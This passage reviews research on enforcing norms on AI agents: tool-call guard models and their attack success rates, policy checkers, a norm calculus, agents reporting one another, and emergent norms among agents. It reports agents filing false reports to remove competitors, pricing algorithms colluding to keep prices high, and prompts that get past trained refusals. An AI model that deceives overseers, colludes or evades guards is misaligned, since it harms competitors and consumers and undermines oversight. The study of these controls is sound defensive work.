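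The researchers trained a guard model on this task and tested it in 254 new scenarios. After ten rounds of training, about 8% of attacks still succeeded, both in scenarios like those in training and in less familiar ones. This rate may be low enough for occasional mistakes but not for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The attack rate also doesn't measure how many lawful calls a guard blocks, so a guard that blocked everything would have a rate of zero.

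*PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second language model that reads the conversation and checks only the calls that would change something. If it blocks a call, it deletes that step from the agent's history and returns an error with advice on fixing the problem. Like AMELI's governors, it stands between the agent and its environment, but the advice gives the agent a better chance of finishing the task. In the main tests, GPT-5.4 served as both agent and checker, so the checker may misread a policy in the same way as the agent.

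Checks of this kind handle prohibitions better than obligations. If an agent forgets to buy a ticket, there is no tool call to block. The designer can attach the duty to a later step, so that the check blocks boarding until the agent has a ticket, but some duties, such as warning residents about a flood, may have no later step to block. The checks can also miss a prohibited act, such as making a false promise to a customer, if it involves no tool call.

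### A norm calculus beside the model

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, combines a language model's judgement with fixed rules. The system checks incoming requests, tool calls and finished replies. In a full check, it works as follows:

1. A language model rates several features of the proposed action, such as its tone or whether it reveals internal web addresses. Each feature has an importance and a degree of mismatch, both up to 5.
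2. The system multiplies the two numbers for each feature, adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total.
3. If the score is below a threshold, normally 0.35, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, a deterministic calculus compares the norms involved and either prohibits the action, constrains it or lets it through. It also lists the rules it applied.

In one example, the agent plans to email debugging output. The five features add up to 64 out of 125, a score of 0.51. Email has stricter thresholds, and a score of 0.50 or higher means rejection.

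Averaging can hide one serious fault when the other features are harmless. Suppose an email is perfect except that it goes to someone who is on the approved list but is entirely the wrong recipient. The recipient's suitability has an importance of 4, so the score is 4 × 5 / 125 = 0.16. This is below even the stricter email threshold of 0.30, so the agent sends the email without consulting the calculus. A designer could avoid this by also setting a limit for each feature.

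The calculus ranks norms on 14 levels, and a norm on a higher level overrides one on a lower level. Legal norms rank above physical safety, so a minor traffic rule would override somebody's safety unless the designer had classified saving them in advance as an ethical duty, which ranks highest.

Brady tested the calculus on all 7,056 pairs of the 84 possible kinds of norm. It reached a verdict on every pair and never gave the same pair different verdicts, and making a norm stronger never weakened its standing. Half of the pairs were easy, because the calculus ignores norms that require something impossible. Like SocialBot's perfect score, these results are good evidence of consistency but don't show that the verdicts are right.

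Brady also ran the whole system for 23 days with a single user. The system rejected 1,208 of 4,835 items and asked for changes to another 594. Brady was still adjusting the thresholds during the run and doesn't claim the results show that the system is safe. Brady could reconstruct individual decisions from the logs, which is harder when a model simply follows its prompt.

### Reports and sanctions among agents

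The operator of an open platform may be unable to check every agent's actions, so in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) have agents report one another. They simulated marketing agents competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. All the agents had the norms in their prompts, but half were "bad". The researchers told some of the bad agents to win at all costs and trained others on unrelated bad data, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code.

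At first, any report removed the accused agent from the simulation. Bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors, even when nobody had trained or told them to. When the bad agents had been trained on the unrelated data, reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones on social media and in the chatbot market. In the fishing simulation, these bad agents mostly reported real violations, probably because removing firms that overfished left more fish for them.

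Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. The scores below are for bad agents trained on unrelated data. A score of 1 means that a mechanism does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores mean that it removes more bad agents for each good one it removes.

| Mechanism | Response to a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
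| Checked | remove the accused if a small language model confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | as Checked, but remove the reporter if the report is invalid | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | weight reports by the reporter's record, and check once they carry enough weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | as RepVote, but punish each further false report more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

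In EscRepVote, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has this reputation:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. If *k* is 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. By this formula, the agent needs six valid reports to recover from the first mistake and 18 to recover from both. This is hard on an honest agent that misjudges a situation, but the agent loses only influence, whereas under Backfire one mistake would remove it.

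EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Backfire came first more often, five times to EscRepVote's four, but did worse than random in one case. An operator who knows that the bad agents will file many false reports might choose Backfire, but EscRepVote is safer for an operator who doesn't know what to expect.

Sanctions apply only after a violation, so they suit misleading adverts better than evacuations. They also depend on someone noticing and reporting the violation, and on a reliable way to check the report.

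### Behaviour learned without plans

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, so it may have no explicit plans for a norm layer to inspect. The pipeline in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds advisers that represent different stakeholders and argue for and against applying a norm, such as a ban on speeding, in the current situation. A symbolic program weighs these arguments to decide whether the norm applies, and its decision guides what the agent learns. Another algorithm extracts the arguments from data, since writing them all by hand would be slow.

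People can read why a norm applied, but not exactly what the agent learned from it. The thesis leaves formal guarantees for future work.

### Can an optimising system respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot respond to norms, however good they become. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To respond to norms, a system must treat some boundaries as absolute, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.
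2. Training on human feedback combines all values into a single reward, so the system can trade any value for another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
3. A system that always maximises reward never stops. It only moves on to the next best option.
4. Therefore, such a system can imitate obedience to norms but cannot be governed by them.

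Sarma is right that training a model to refuse does not guarantee refusal. Cleverly worded prompts can get around trained refusals, which is a good reason to put a check outside the model. But the argument for impossibility has several weaknesses.

The reward is used only during training. When the finished model writes a plan, it chooses each word according to probabilities. Training could produce a model that trades norms off against other goals or one that reliably stops when a norm requires it, and only testing can show which. Sarma replies that choosing words at random is not the same as stopping on principle. This is true, but it doesn't rule out training a model that reliably stops.

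Optimisation also doesn't have to trade one value for another. In non-emergency mode, Tummala and Inclezan's driving agent won't accept even one penalty point, however much time that would save. Sarma objects that a strict ranking hides a threshold at which the system turns to its second goal, but this agent does so only when plans tie exactly on penalty points.

Sarma describes the missing mechanism functionally, as one that is triggered by detecting a boundary and interrupts the process directly. A check on tool calls seems to fit this description, but Sarma doesn't count it because it manages the model from outside and enforces only a list of rules. The point about lists is fair, though a checker that is itself a language model can apply a general policy to unlisted cases. The checker is outside the model, but the norm layer of a BDI agent is often a separate component too. If the question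 is whether the agent as a whole responds to norms, it is unclear why the checker should not count as part of the agent.

Sarma also holds that outside observers can show that the mechanism is absent but never that it is present. If so, no test result could be evidence that a machine has it. An agent that treated every norm as an absolute boundary would also be a poor rescuer, because it could never break the speed limit to reach an accident.

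Some of Sarma's practical advice is sound even if the argument fails. People should check the substance of important outputs and need enough time to do so. Otherwise they end up checking only whether an answer looks right.

### Norms that no designer put there

The dispute so far concerns norms that people give to agents, but groups of agents may also develop their own. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that classical research on multi-agent systems assumes a designer has built a norm mechanism into each agent. Researchers usually count a norm as established once a fixed share of the agents, between 35% and 100% depending on the study, has adopted a behaviour through that mechanism. This definition makes sense when researchers build the agents themselves. But nobody designed such a mechanism into a language model, so we can't use the definition to find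 out whether a group of models has norms.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests of a group's behaviour instead:

- Do the agents come to behave more alike?
- Does the shared behaviour depend, now or in the past, on agents rewarding or punishing one another?
- Do different groups in similar conditions settle on different behaviours?

They contrast two examples from markets. Trading firms push one another to trade ever faster, but this competition always ends at the highest speed the technology allows, so it fails the third test. In another study, learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms arrived at different prices.

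The third test is debatable. If every society forbade killing, the ban would fail the test and so would not count as a norm. The test does suit conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

Under this definition, an agent could have a norm that appears in nobody's instructions. A pricing agent might obey every rule in its prompt and pass every check on its tool calls, and still help keep prices high because others punish it for lowering them. A norm layer that contains only the rules people wrote would omit this norm.
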